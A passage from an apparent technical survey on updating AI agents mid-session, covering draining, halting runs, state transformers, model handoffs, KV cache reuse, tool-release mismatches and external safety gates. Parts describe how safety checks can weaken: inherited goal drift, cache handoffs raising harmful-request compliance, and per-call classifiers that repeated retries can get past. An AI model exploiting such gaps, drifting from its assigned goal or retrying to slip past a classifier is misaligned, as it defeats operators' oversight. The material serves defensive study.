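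An agent that handles long tasks may never have a moment when none is open. Suppose its invoices arrive at random, ten a day, and each stays open for three days on average. At any moment about 30 are open, and the chance that none is open is e⁻³⁰, or roughly one in ten trillion. Draining removes the need to wait for such a moment by sending new invoices to the new version while the old version finishes the open ones. But with the seven-day approval window in Cloudflare's sample code, draining could take a week.

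A week is too long if the update fixes a safety fault. Suppose someone discovers that a forged email can make version 1 pay a fraudster. Draining would leave version 1 handling every open invoice, including any from the fraudster. Switching immediately removes the fault but risks a failure like the $800 payment. The operator could also halt the open sessions and restart their invoices under version 2. A halted agent takes no further steps, so it can't violate a safety property. Suppliers wait longer for an answer, but for an agent that spends money, a delay is usually better than a wrong payment.

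### Halting a run and keeping its useful work

Halting an agent immediately is hard because, when a server cancels a request, text that the model has already generated may still be in a queue, and the hardware may still be computing the next step. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, tested this on vLLM, a program for running language models. Across 18 cancelled requests, 170 tokens reached the receiving application after cancellation.

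Their system, RETIRE, is for cases where an agent's plan changes in the middle of a run, for example because the user corrects it or a tool fails. RETIRE gives every run a version number, and the server releases output only if its number is current. A change of plan has five stages:

1. **Advance.** The server raises the version number. From then on it discards any output from the old run, including text that is already in a queue.
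2. **Fence.** The server starts no new work for the old run. Work in progress continues only to the next safe point, a boundary in the model's computation where it can stop.
3. **Align.** The server finds the longest opening stretch of text that the old and new runs share and that the old run has finished processing. It checks that the stored results for this stretch, known as the KV cache, come from the same model and settings and belong to the same customer.
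4. **Resume.** The new run starts from those stored results and processes only the remaining text.
5. **Reclaim.** The server frees the old run's leftover memory in the background.

Quiescence requires old work to finish before the switch. RETIRE instead first withdraws the old run's authority to publish, so its unfinished work can no longer affect what the user sees.

In the tests, RETIRE released no tokens from old runs. It also shortened the wait for the new run's first token by a median of 17.1%, from about 1.13 to 0.95 seconds. Halting the old run sooner gave a 5.6% reduction by itself, and reusing stored results gave 10.3%. When nobody interrupted a run, the extra checks slowed text generation by about 1%.

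Zhang and colleagues also replayed the busiest two minutes from a month of a coding agent's records, which contained 24 changes of plan in three bursts. They kept the original timing but replaced the agent's real work with a standard prompt. Ordinary cancellation let through 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final plans produced any output. RETIRE let through no obsolete tokens, and all nine made progress.

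All of these tests changed the plan but kept the weights. New weights would fail the check at the Align stage because the stored results were computed with the old weights. The new model would therefore have to process the whole transcript again. In one test, processing 4,080 tokens from scratch took about four seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds when stored results were reused. The version number should work as well for new weights as for new plans. Once the server raised it, no further output from the old weights would reach the user.

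However, the version number controls only output that is still on the server. RETIRE leaves external actions to the software that runs the agent, so it can't recall a payment already sent. It wouldn't prevent the $800 payment either, because the approval is in the invoice's record before the switch.

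## What happens to the context a session carries into the new version?

An operator who can't wait for a safe moment can still prevent the $800 payment by changing the invoice's record during the switch. The state transformer, T, makes this change. Researchers have worked out rules for what T must do for ordinary programs, but those rules cover only some of the kinds of state that AI sessions carry.

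### Converting a program's data

A type is the form in which a program stores one kind of value. An invoice record might hold an amount and a recipient. If the new version also stores a currency, every existing record needs one. Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues (2007), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, studied such changes in Proteus, a small formal language for reasoning about updates. When an update changes a type from an old form τ to a new form τ′, the programmer supplies a type transformer

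c : τ → τ′

and the system applies it to the existing values of that type. For the invoices, c could copy the amount and recipient and set the currency to US dollars. Few types change in a typical release. Between two versions of the Linux kernel, Stoyle and colleagues counted 36 changes among 1,214 record types, and 21 of them added or removed a field.

A system can convert all the values at once, pausing the program while it searches memory, or it can convert each value when the program next uses it. The second method shortens the pause but runs the transformer later, when other things may have changed. For example, if a new version stores amounts in euros and the transformer looks up the current exchange rate, two identical invoices can end up with different amounts because someone opened one on Friday and the other on Monday.

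Proteus also requires representation consistency, which means that all parts of the program must use the same form of a type at any given time. Stoyle and colleagues considered two ways to relax this rule and rejected both. One is to give new code a converted copy and leave the original for old code. But if old code marks its copy of an invoice as paid, the new code's copy remains unpaid, and new code may pay the invoice again. The other is to convert values back whenever old code needs them, which can lose information. An invoice for 400 euros would lose its currency when converted to the old form and return to the new code as 400 dollars.

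Proteus enforces representation consistency through con-freeness, the looser of the two automatic timing rules that Hayden and colleagues tested. This rule lets old code pass along a converted value if the code doesn't rely on the value's form.

This protects the form of the data but not its meaning. In the payments agent, "approved" is a yes-or-no mark in both versions, so Proteus would accept the update without any transformer. Only someone who knows that the mark's meaning has changed can see that the agent needs one.

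### Cancelling the old approvals

The simplest repair is to cancel every approval from version 1 that hasn't yet led to a payment:

```
T(state):
    for each invoice in state:
        if invoice.approved and not invoice.paid:
            invoice.approved = false
            send invoice to version 2's approval step
```

After T runs, the only invoices still marked approved are ones that version 1 has paid, and version 1's pay tool rejected anything above $500. Version 2's invariant therefore holds when version 2 takes over, so its proof applies to the inherited session. The $800 invoice goes back to the approval step, which rejects it.

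Removing the mark only from invoices above $500 would preserve valid approvals, but the developer would have to identify every way in which version 2's checks are stricter. Cancelling all approvals avoids that, but people must then approve some invoices twice. The update point must also be chosen carefully, because if version 1 has sent the money but not yet recorded the payment, T reopens the invoice and version 2 may pay it again.

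An AI agent's transcript may also contain an earlier message saying that the invoice is approved. Changing the database leaves that message in place, so the model may tell the supplier that payment is on its way. T should therefore also add a message explaining that the old approvals no longer count. The pay tool can enforce the database change, but nothing forces the model to act on the message.

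### The parts of an AI session

| Part | What it contains | What a different model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Messages, tool calls and their results | The same text |
| Summaries | Shortened accounts of earlier parts of the session | The same text |
| Long-term memory | Notes and files kept between sessions | The same text, if it looks them up |
| Hidden reasoning | Text the model generates before its visible reply | Depends on the provider's rules |
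| KV cache | Stored results of the model's internal calculations | Usually nothing, so it recomputes them |

The KV cache is specific to a model's weights. As a model processes text, its attention layers compute two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. To generate the next token, the model uses the keys to calculate how relevant each earlier token is, then combines the values accordingly. Servers store the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit* page, a conversation on the company's platform needs a new cache when it moves to another model.

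Hidden reasoning is text, but a provider may restrict which models can read it. Anthropic's API returns it in encrypted blocks, which the developer's program sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* page, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1. If a conversation moves from Fable to Opus, the API drops those blocks, Opus answers without them, and the response lists what was dropped. If the developer changes the prompt, the tools or an earlier message, the request may fail on models that check for such changes, unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected reasoning instead.

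Transcripts, summaries and memories have no comparable check. Any language model accepts any text, so type checking would not reveal anything that needs converting. The new model can process the whole conversation and still interpret it differently from the old model, which wrote half of it.

### How another model's history changes performance

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect of a single handoff among nine models. Model A wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, and model B wrote the last one. For each conversation e, they compared the result with B's score when it wrote all the replies itself:

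δ(e) = score of A followed by B − score of B alone.

The study tested every pairing on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. Each CoQA conversation is a series of questions about a passage. Each Multi-IF conversation has three turns, and every turn adds new requirements, such as a format or a required word. Of the 72 pairings of different models, 16 had statistically significant effects on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, compared with about four expected by chance. On Multi-IF, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 7.6 percentage points when it took over from GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano gained 13.1 points when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of that gain may come from Sonnet's earlier replies, because the score also depends on how well those replies met their requirements.

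The CoQA results are easier to interpret because only the last answer is scored and the passage stays in the conversation. DeepSeek-v3.2 still lost 4.5 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes stay consistent with earlier answers instead of going back to the passage. They recommend replaying old conversations through a candidate model before an upgrade, which would test the handoff between versions that tests starting with new conversations miss.

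A model that writes only the last reply has no chance to recover from a bad start. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied longer runs, in which coding agents switched models partway through fixing real software problems. Each pair had a weaker, cheaper model and a stronger one from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol). Across 58,000 runs, the researchers varied when the switch happened and how much of the history the second model received. The second model always kept the first model's file edits. The table shows how much of the gap in success rate between the two models each combination of switch time and history closed.

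| What the second model received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Edited files only | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A stronger model did better without the weaker model's history. Most upgrades go from weaker to stronger, so the usual practice of passing on the transcript unchanged may be a poor choice for them. When Claude Opus continued from Haiku's full history, it solved 69.2% of the problems at $1.61 each. When it started again from the original problem, it solved 79.2% at $0.90 each, including the cost of Haiku's abandoned work. A weaker model, however, did better with at least some of the stronger model's history.

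One reason may be that models pick up habits from the history they inherit. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of related tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search, changing the model partway through each sequence. Inheriting a weaker model's history generally lowered performance, even when the old and new models would have succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks. Inherited mistakes therefore can't fully explain the drop.

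To measure habits, the researchers counted behaviours such as how often a model mentions verifying something. Let v_X and v_Y be the rates for models X and Y when each works from its own history, and v_X→Y the rate for Y after it inherits X's history. The shift is

π = (v_X→Y − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y).

A value of 0 means Y kept its own behavior, and 1 means it matched X. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions budgets and verification more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it mentioned them almost as rarely as the smaller model did. Similarly, an upgraded payments agent could check invoices less carefully in sessions that began before the upgrade than in new ones.

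Summarising the history reduced this effect but improved performance in only one direction of the switch. When the 27B model took over from the 4B model, using summaries instead of the full history raised its average score from 23.7 to 29.9. When the 4B model took over from the 27B model, summaries lowered the score from 28.6 to 14.7. A summary could also leave out a user's instruction never to pay a certain supplier, a risk these scores don't measure.

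### Inheriting a broken goal

Those three studies measured task performance. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested something closer to safety: whether an agent keeps to the goal in its system prompt. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio and had to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged them to reduce emissions instead. At each step, the researchers measured drift as

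0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

Drift is 0 when all the money follows the assigned goal and 1 when all of it goes against that goal. Working alone for 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed near 0. The researchers then had other models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when working alone, generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

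Both Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash would have passed a test that started each model afresh. But the experiment is small. The new models all inherited the same bad run, each had ten attempts, and none dates from later than 2025. Results from a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the environment.

Menon and colleagues also tested changing the prompt while keeping the same model. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they edited the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. An operator who tightens a rule in the prompt therefore can't assume that open sessions will follow it, even though every later request includes the new wording.

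### Reusing a cache under different weights

Reprocessing a long transcript takes time, so researchers have tried to convert one model's KV cache into another's. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, built what amounts to a state transformer for the cache. They used 500 sample texts to fit a separate linear formula to predict each part of the new model's cache from the old model's cache. Converting a cache was 2.7 to 25 times faster than reprocessing the text.

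How well the conversion worked depended on the models. On four of six pairs, the receiving model kept 73% to 98% of its usual accuracy across five benchmarks, but on the other two it kept only 42% to 44%. These averages include some large losses. Moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 preserved 73% of accuracy overall but only 18% on a set of maths problems. A failed conversion doesn't crash the program, because the result is still a cache of the right size and shape. Heo and colleagues measured only task performance, but *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) reports that repeated handoffs of this kind significantly increased compliance with harmful requests in 16 of 24 settings.

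Some training systems skip the conversion and let new weights use the old cache. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and a training program adjusts the model's weights according to the results. Waiting for the longest attempts to finish leaves hardware idle. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by briefly pausing generation, loading the new weights and continuing each unfinished attempt from where it stopped. In the paper's tests, the model learned about twice as fast as with a conventional method.

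A sequence generated this way may span two or more sets of weights, and the cache entries for its early tokens still come from the old ones. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, the new version could not have reached this state from its own start. According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), Piché and colleagues found that reusing the old entries barely changed the model's output probabilities on single-turn reasoning problems. *Arctic-SWE* trained an agent on longer tasks, using a model that also keeps other kinds of internal state. In that setting, the old entries did shift the probabilities, so the system discards all caches after each weight change and reprocesses the history.

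Training can tolerate some mismatch because each change to the weights is usually small and the training program can correct for it afterwards. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that keeps the old cache, records which weights generated each sequence, and adjusts how much each token counts in training. In deployment, an operator can't correct a reply that a user has already acted on.

*CacheReforge* (2026) shows that reusing an old cache can undo much of the improvement from a model update. The experiment repeatedly updated a model through an adapter, a small set of weights added to the main ones. After 32 updates, the model's score had risen from 53.84% to 58.79% with a fresh cache, but only to 54.75% with the old one, a loss of about four-fifths of the improvement. On a benchmark of questions that require several documents, the old cache eliminated the entire gain. Updates to some parts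 of the model led to almost no such loss. The study measured task scores, but new weights that fix a safety fault could lose their effect in the same way if an operator keeps old caches to save time.

### When a safety check changes the model

Claude Fable 5 has the same kind of automatic switch as Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests for possible misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and at launch Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests they flagged. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, saved memories and search results, so a document the user has never read can trigger the switch.

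Developers who use Fable 5 in their own products must turn this fallback on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* page explains what the second model then receives:

- If the classifier acts before Fable has produced any output, the second model gets the original request, including the conversation so far.
- If it acts while the user is already receiving a reply, the second model also gets the visible text of the unfinished reply and continues from there. It doesn't get unfinished tool calls.
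- If it acts partway through a reply that the user hasn't begun to receive, the second model gets the original request without the unfinished reply.

The second model can't read Fable's hidden reasoning in any of these cases. If Fable has noticed that a supplier's email looks forged but hasn't yet mentioned this in a visible message, the second model takes over the task without the warning.

Continuing an unfinished reply carries a different risk, because the opening may already have begun to answer a harmful request. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) reports a small test in which a tiny model on the user's device started each reply and a much larger model finished it. Of 80 requests that the models should not have answered directly, the tiny model refused 31. The larger model made 33 of the other 49 replies harmless but failed on the remaining 16. The test doesn't show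 how many of those 16 requests the larger model would have handled safely if it had written the whole reply.

After a fallback, later requests in the conversation normally go straight to the second model for about an hour, but Anthropic warns developers that the original model may run again at any time. If several agents work together, only the one whose request the classifier flagged changes models, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. A single task can therefore move back and forth between models or run on both at once.

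The fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 relies partly on Opus being less capable. But Ganz and colleagues found that weaker models solved more coding problems when they continued a stronger model's work, so testing Opus by itself may understate what it can do with a transcript from Fable. The danger is limited because classifiers have screened Fable's earlier replies and Opus has its own safeguards. The coding experiments also didn't involve dangerous tasks, so they don't measure how much extra help a malicious user would get.

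## Can one action be formed under one version and carried out under another?

An operator can avoid converting a session's state by running each unit of work entirely under the version that began it, a requirement called version consistency. Programmers can enforce it within a single program, and network engineers have proved what it guarantees across many machines. Enforcing it for an AI agent is harder because the model writes a tool call and someone else's software carries it out, sometimes days later.

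### Marking work that must not mix versions

Neamtiu, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Contextual Effects for Version-Consistent Dynamic Software Updating and Safe Concurrent Programming*, give an example like this one:

```
Old version            New version

h():                   h():
    f()                    f()
    g()

f():                   f():
    ...                    ...
                           g()
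```

The new version moves the call to `g` from `h` into `f`. If the update arrives after `h` has started but before it calls `f`, the old `h` calls the new `f`, which calls `g`, and then calls `g` again itself. If `g` sends a payment, the supplier gets the money twice.

To prevent this, the programmer marks the body of `h` as a transaction. The updating system then enforces transactional version consistency, so the transaction behaves as if it had run entirely under the old version or entirely under the new one. An update can still take effect partway through if it changes either nothing that the transaction has already used or nothing that the transaction may still use, which is the same test described earlier for multi-threaded servers.

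The system therefore has to know what lies before and after each possible update point. Neamtiu and colleagues work this out by analysing the source code before the program runs. For each piece of code, the analysis computes its contextual effects: the sets α and ω from that test, for what the transaction may use before and after it, and a set ε for what the code itself may use. If one piece of code, numbered 1, runs just before another, numbered 2, then

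ω₁ = ε₂ ∪ ω₂ and α₂ = α₁ ∪ ε₁.

Suppose a transaction calls `f`, writes to a variable `v` and then calls `g`. Just after the write, α is {`f`, `v`} and ω is {`g`}. An update that changes only `f` or only `g` can go ahead, but one that changes both has to wait.

The analysis includes everything the code might use, so it sometimes rejects a harmless update. A system could instead record what each transaction does, apply the update immediately, and undo the transaction if the two turn out to conflict. Neamtiu and colleagues decided against this, partly because a program can't take back a message it has already sent over a network.

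They proved the guarantee for a small formal language. In the proof, every function and variable carries a list of the versions in which its current definition is valid. When an update leaves a definition unchanged, it adds the new version to that definition's list. Each transaction logs these lists as it runs and can finish only if its own version appears in all of them. The theorem shows that a program that passes the analysis never fails this check. *Practical Dynamic Software Updating* (Neamtiu, 2008) extends version consistency to multi-threaded programs.

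The guarantee depends on how the programmer marks transactions. A transaction can contain smaller ones, and whatever the inner ones use doesn't count toward the outer one. If a programmer marks the handling of an invoice as one transaction, but also marks approval and payment as transactions inside it, the system will allow an update between them, and the $800 payment can happen again. Neamtiu and colleagues defend this rule for inner transactions that don't depend on their surroundings, and accept that other programs may need a stricter one.

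They tested the analysis on 12 updates to vsftpd, with between 344 and 484 possible update points in each version. For ten of the updates, only eight or nine points were version-consistent, and at most about a third of those were in the middle of a transaction. A check on types alone was far more permissive. In one update it accepted all 471 points, although only nine were version-consistent.

The numbers are low partly because vsftpd keeps much of its session data in one large record, and the analysis treats a use of any part as a use of the whole. An AI session's transcript causes a similar problem because the model reads it at every step. The system also counts everything the state transformer touches as part of the update. A transformer that adds a message to the transcript, such as the one that cancelled old approvals, would therefore conflict with both α and ω in the middle of a task.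 The rule would forbid that update even though the transformer makes it safe. Version consistency prevents errors from mixing versions, but it also forbids some mixed runs that are harmless.

### Why the guarantee is strong for network packets

A network's switches hold rules about where to send each packet of data, and an operator can't change every switch at the same instant. Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Abstractions for Network Update*, describe a network that must block SSH, a protocol for remote logins, when it comes from guests, but must allow it from students. An entry switch sends each packet through one of three filters:

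| | Guests go through | Students go through | Filters that block SSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old configuration | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 1 |
| New configuration | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filters 1 and 2 |

Both configurations follow the policy. But if the entry switch changes first, guests' SSH packets go through filter 2 before it starts blocking them. If filter 2 changes first, it blocks the students. Changing every switch simultaneously wouldn't solve the problem either, because a student's packet might already be on its way to filter 2.

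Reitblatt and colleagues instead require per-packet consistency, under which either the old configuration or the new one handles each packet for its whole journey. A packet's trace is the list of places it visits, with its contents at each place. Let O be the set of traces possible under the old configuration, N the set possible under the new one, and U the set that can occur during the update. Per-packet consistency means that

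U ⊆ O ∪ N.

Now take any property P of single traces, such as "no guest's SSH packet gets out". If both configurations have the property, then O ⊆ P and N ⊆ P, so

U ⊆ O ∪ N ⊆ P.

The property therefore holds throughout the update. The same argument covers every property the two configurations share, so the operator doesn't have to say which ones matter. The converse is also true. An update that preserves every shared property must be per-packet consistent, because "every trace is in O or N" is itself a property that both configurations have. Reitblatt and colleagues checked their main theorems with Coq, a program that verifies proofs.

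This removes most of the work of verifying an update, because an operator can run an existing checker on the old and new configurations without considering mixtures of the two. The checker Reitblatt and colleagues used took under a second for networks with tens of switches, but more than an hour for some with hundreds.

The controller first installs the new rules on the internal switches, where they apply only to packets stamped with the new version number. It then tells the switches at the edge of the network to start stamping incoming packets with that number. Packets already inside the network keep their old stamp and follow the old rules. In tests, keeping both sets of rules could nearly double the number a switch had to hold. Sukapuram and Barua point out in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates* that the method also doesn't specify how to tell when the last old packet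 has left and the operator can delete the old rules.

### What happens when sessions share data

The same argument would apply to an AI service that kept each session on one version of everything, if sessions didn't affect one another. Any safety property of single sessions that both versions have would then hold throughout a rollout. As with any draining, the old sessions would keep any faults that the new version fixes.

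But the argument doesn't cover properties that involve several sessions. Suppose a company's agent may spend $10,000 a day in total. Version 1 records its spending in one table and version 2 in another. If each version's sessions spend $8,000 on the day of a rollout, the total is $16,000, even though every session ran under a single version and either version alone would have kept to the limit. Reitblatt and colleagues likewise exclude relations between packets, such as whether they arrive in order.

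Shared data is a problem even for properties of a single session. In the network model, a switch's treatment of a packet depends only on the packet, its location and the current rules, whereas agents read records that other sessions have written. If a version 1 session approves an $800 invoice and a separate version 2 session pays it, each session stays on one version, but the second starts from a record that version 2 would never have produced. The second session's run is therefore in neither O nor N, and the proof doesn't apply.

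Reitblatt and colleagues also define per-flow consistency, which extends their guarantee to groups of related packets by keeping all the packets in one connection on the same configuration. A load balancer needs this because moving a connection to another server midway would break it. They left the formal proof to future work. An operator could similarly group all the sessions that work on one invoice, but every session in the company shares the daily spending limit, so the group would have to include all of them.

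### A private repository that becomes public

Keeping a session on one version is also difficult when its tools belong to other companies. A model chooses a tool based on its name, description and accepted arguments. As *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes, the model can't see the code that will run and has to assume that the description matches it. The model then writes a call with the tool's name and arguments, but an ordinary call under the Model Context Protocol doesn't identify the release whose description the model read.

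Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, show how this can go wrong with GitHub's own tool server. Its tool for creating a code repository has an optional field called `private`. In version 1.4, which GitHub (2026) published on 17 June, leaving the field out creates a private repository. In version 1.3, leaving it out creates a public one. The failure takes four steps:

1. The model reads version 1.4's description. The user wants a private repository, so the model correctly gives only a name.
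2. The call waits for a person to approve it.
3. The operator rolls the server back to version 1.3.
4. The person approves the call, and version 1.3 requests a public repository.

Neither the model nor the approver made a mistake, and the call is valid in both versions. Rollback was harmless in the payments example, but here it causes the failure. Kim and Kang confirmed the two defaults by running the released servers and recording the requests the servers made, without creating real repositories. They found a similar reversal in Microsoft's Azure server. If a call omits a particular setting, an older release leaves the new resource open to the public internet, while the newer release turns that setting off by default.

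This mismatch can also happen without a rollback if two releases are running side by side. Kim and Kang put two copies of each GitHub server version behind a load balancer that chose among them at random. Every call that the model wrote for version 1.4 but that reached version 1.3 requested a public repository. A recent change to the Model Context Protocol makes such routing easier. According to the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the specification released on 28 July removed sessions, so any request can go to any copy of a server. GitHub had already added support for this to its server.

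Telling the agent about the change may not help either. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a call to a made-up tool, and the tool's default recipient changed while the call waited for permission. The server sent the usual notice that its tools had changed, but the agent software kept the call as written. All 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient.

Writing `private: true` in the call prevents the GitHub failure because both versions interpret it the same way. But some releases differ in ways their descriptions don't show. An older release of DBHub, a database tool, lets one command change the database even in read-only mode, while a newer release with the same description rejects that command. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which checks each request against an approved contract with a version number, treats changes in behavior that leave the declaration unchanged as a separate problem.

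### When may another release carry out the call?

The simplest remedy is exact pinning, which records the release the model saw and lets only that release carry out the call. This works until the operator retires that release. Every pending call then has to stop, including calls that would have had the same effect on the new release.

Kim and Kang's alternative, formation-consistent dispatch, sometimes allows a replacement release to carry out a pending call. It separates three decisions:

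- **Compatible:** would the replacement's effects stay within what this particular call may do?
- **Authorised:** did the record made when the model wrote the call name this replacement?
- **Eligible:** has the original release finished retiring?

A replacement can carry out the call only if all three answers are yes.

To judge compatibility, the system uses a reviewed profile, which tells an analysis program how to read one part of a tool's source code. For GitHub, the program finds the code that handles `private` and extracts the default for each release. It then applies that default to the arguments in the call. If the call contains only a name, version 1.3 would make the repository public, which exceeds the permission for a private one. If the call contains `private: true`, version 1.3 stays within the permission. The decision depends on two inclusions:

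actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects.

The system checks that the predicted effects are permitted. It takes on trust that the profile predicts every relevant effect.

Authorisation follows a rule that a pending call's authority may only shrink. Let A(t) be the set of releases that may carry out the call at time t, with t = 0 when the model writes it. Then

A(t₂) ⊆ A(t₁) ⊆ A(0) whenever t₂ ≥ t₁ ≥ 0.

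The set A(0) contains the original release and, in the prototype, at most one replacement. Releases can be removed from the set by expiry or revocation, but none can be added. If a reviewer later certifies another release as compatible, the certificate applies only to new calls. If it also covered earlier calls, the reviewer could extend an approval to software that the approver never considered. This rule makes sense if the approval covers which software acts as well as what it does. Kim and Kang accept that a company could instead approve any future release that meets a complete description of the permitted effects.

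Eligibility rules prevent the system from running a call on the replacement release while its outcome on the original is uncertain. If the original loses its connection after receiving a call, it may already have acted, so sending the call to the replacement could perform the action twice. The original must stop accepting calls, then finish or resolve the ones it has, before the replacement can take over. A final check just before the action confirms that the call has reached the intended release and configuration.

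### Testing the three decisions

Kim and Kang tested four profiles on 32 official releases of the GitHub, Azure and DBHub servers and a reference server for the Git version-control program. The profiles handled 29 releases without changes. In the other three, all from DBHub, the relevant code had moved, so the system referred them to a reviewer. For GitHub and Azure, the researchers built each profile from two releases and then tested it unchanged on eight others. All 16 results matched a separately written check. But the researchers chose the releases around known changes in behaviour, and each profile covers only one operation of one tool. The results show that a profile can keep working across many releases, but they don't establish that most tools could have one.

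They also compared four policies on six pending calls. The test used three repetitions of a call that included `private: true` and three of one that left the field out, with no GPT-style variation. All six calls had approval under GitHub version 1.4, which the researchers then replaced with version 1.3.

| Policy | Calls with `private: true` completed | Calls without the field completed | Public requests | Calls needing new approval |
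|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Reject every call on the replacement | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Allow every call on the replacement | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

The test shows that a single yes-or-no decision for a whole release can't be right for both kinds of call, but it is too small to show how often pinning would stop harmless calls in practice.

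A separate test examined the shrink-only rule on its own by replacing version 1.4 with version 1.5. When the call's original record included a certificate for version 1.5, that version carried out the call in all three trials. When the researchers installed the same certificate after the model had written the call, version 1.5 never carried out that call but carried out a new one in all three trials.

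The researchers also compared formation-consistent dispatch with a simpler system that used the replacement whenever the original became unreachable. In all 20 trials, the simpler system sent a call to the replacement while the original was still handling it. Formation-consistent dispatch prevented this every time.

The checks added less than half a millisecond on one machine and about 10 milliseconds per call in a three-machine setup. With 32 calls at a time, that setup completed 63% as many requests per second as an unprotected one. If the registry of releases goes down, no calls can run.

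### What an operator has to trust

Formation-consistent dispatch doesn't require the operator to trust the system that routes calls and manages rollouts. That system can delay a call or send it to the wrong place, but the later checks stop the wrong release from acting. The operator does have to trust several other parts:

- the agent software that stores the original call and its permissions
- the gateway and registry that check each release's identity
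- the clock and the procedure that settle expiry dates and uncertain outcomes
- the final check, which must cover every route to the action
- the people who register releases and write or review profiles

The registration has to list everything that can change what a call means, including settings, feature flags and outside services. If someone leaves out a relevant flag, the release can behave differently without appearing to have changed. Kim and Kang later added a check that rejects calls to functions outside a reviewed list, and it caught all 12 such calls they inserted as a test. The check can't detect a change in what a listed function does.

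Exact pinning is safer in that nobody has to judge whether two releases are compatible. It still depends on identifying the release correctly, and a version number may not be enough. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical tool calls over weeks and found that seven tools' output changed while their servers' recorded versions stayed the same. But at least three of the seven report live weather or air quality, so much of this change may be ordinary new data.

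For calls with serious consequences, pinning is probably the better default if the operator can keep the old release running until its pending calls finish, or if people can quickly reapprove them. Formation-consistent dispatch is more useful when approvals take days and the operator has to shut down the old release.

Neither method protects a call from changes in the data it acts on. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies cases where an agent checks something, such as a calendar, and another process changes it before the agent acts. Pinning the data's version would stop the action, but it would also stop many harmless ones. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, describe a data snapshot that an agent has read as ready for release. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe.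 Checking at the moment of release whether the snapshot is still eligible distinguishes the two.

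## Which guarantees hold because something outside the model enforces them?

Checking each action before it takes effect can also protect a rule from changes to the model. Suppose the company puts a program called a gate between its payments agent and the bank. The gate forwards any payment of $500 or less and rejects the rest, and nothing the model writes can alter it. Every payment must pass through the gate to reach the bank, so no payment exceeds $500. This limit doesn't depend on the model's weights or prompt, so it still holds after an operator replaces them.

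Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a general version for control systems in which an unverified "generator", such as a language model, proposes actions. Before each decision, the gate works out the set of actions it can certify as safe. It carries out a proposal from that set and otherwise hands control to a separate fallback. The probability of a violation during the run is then at most

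Γ + Σ εₜ + η.

Γ is the chance that the gate is ever wrong about the system's state, εₜ is the chance that it miscalculates the safe set at step t, and η is the chance that the safety argument made at design time fails. None of these terms involves the generator, so the bound stays the same even if someone installs a malicious generator halfway through a run. For the $500 gate, Γ and εₜ are zero because the amount is in the request and the comparison is exact.

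The result doesn't cover a gate that tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits an unsafe one with probability α. If the generator can retry, and the errors are independent, the chance of admitting at least one unsafe action in k attempts is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

If a classifier that judges each tool call misses a call it should block with probability α = 5%, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one such call gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. An update can therefore make the same classifier less protective just by installing a model that retries more often.

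### What the gate needs

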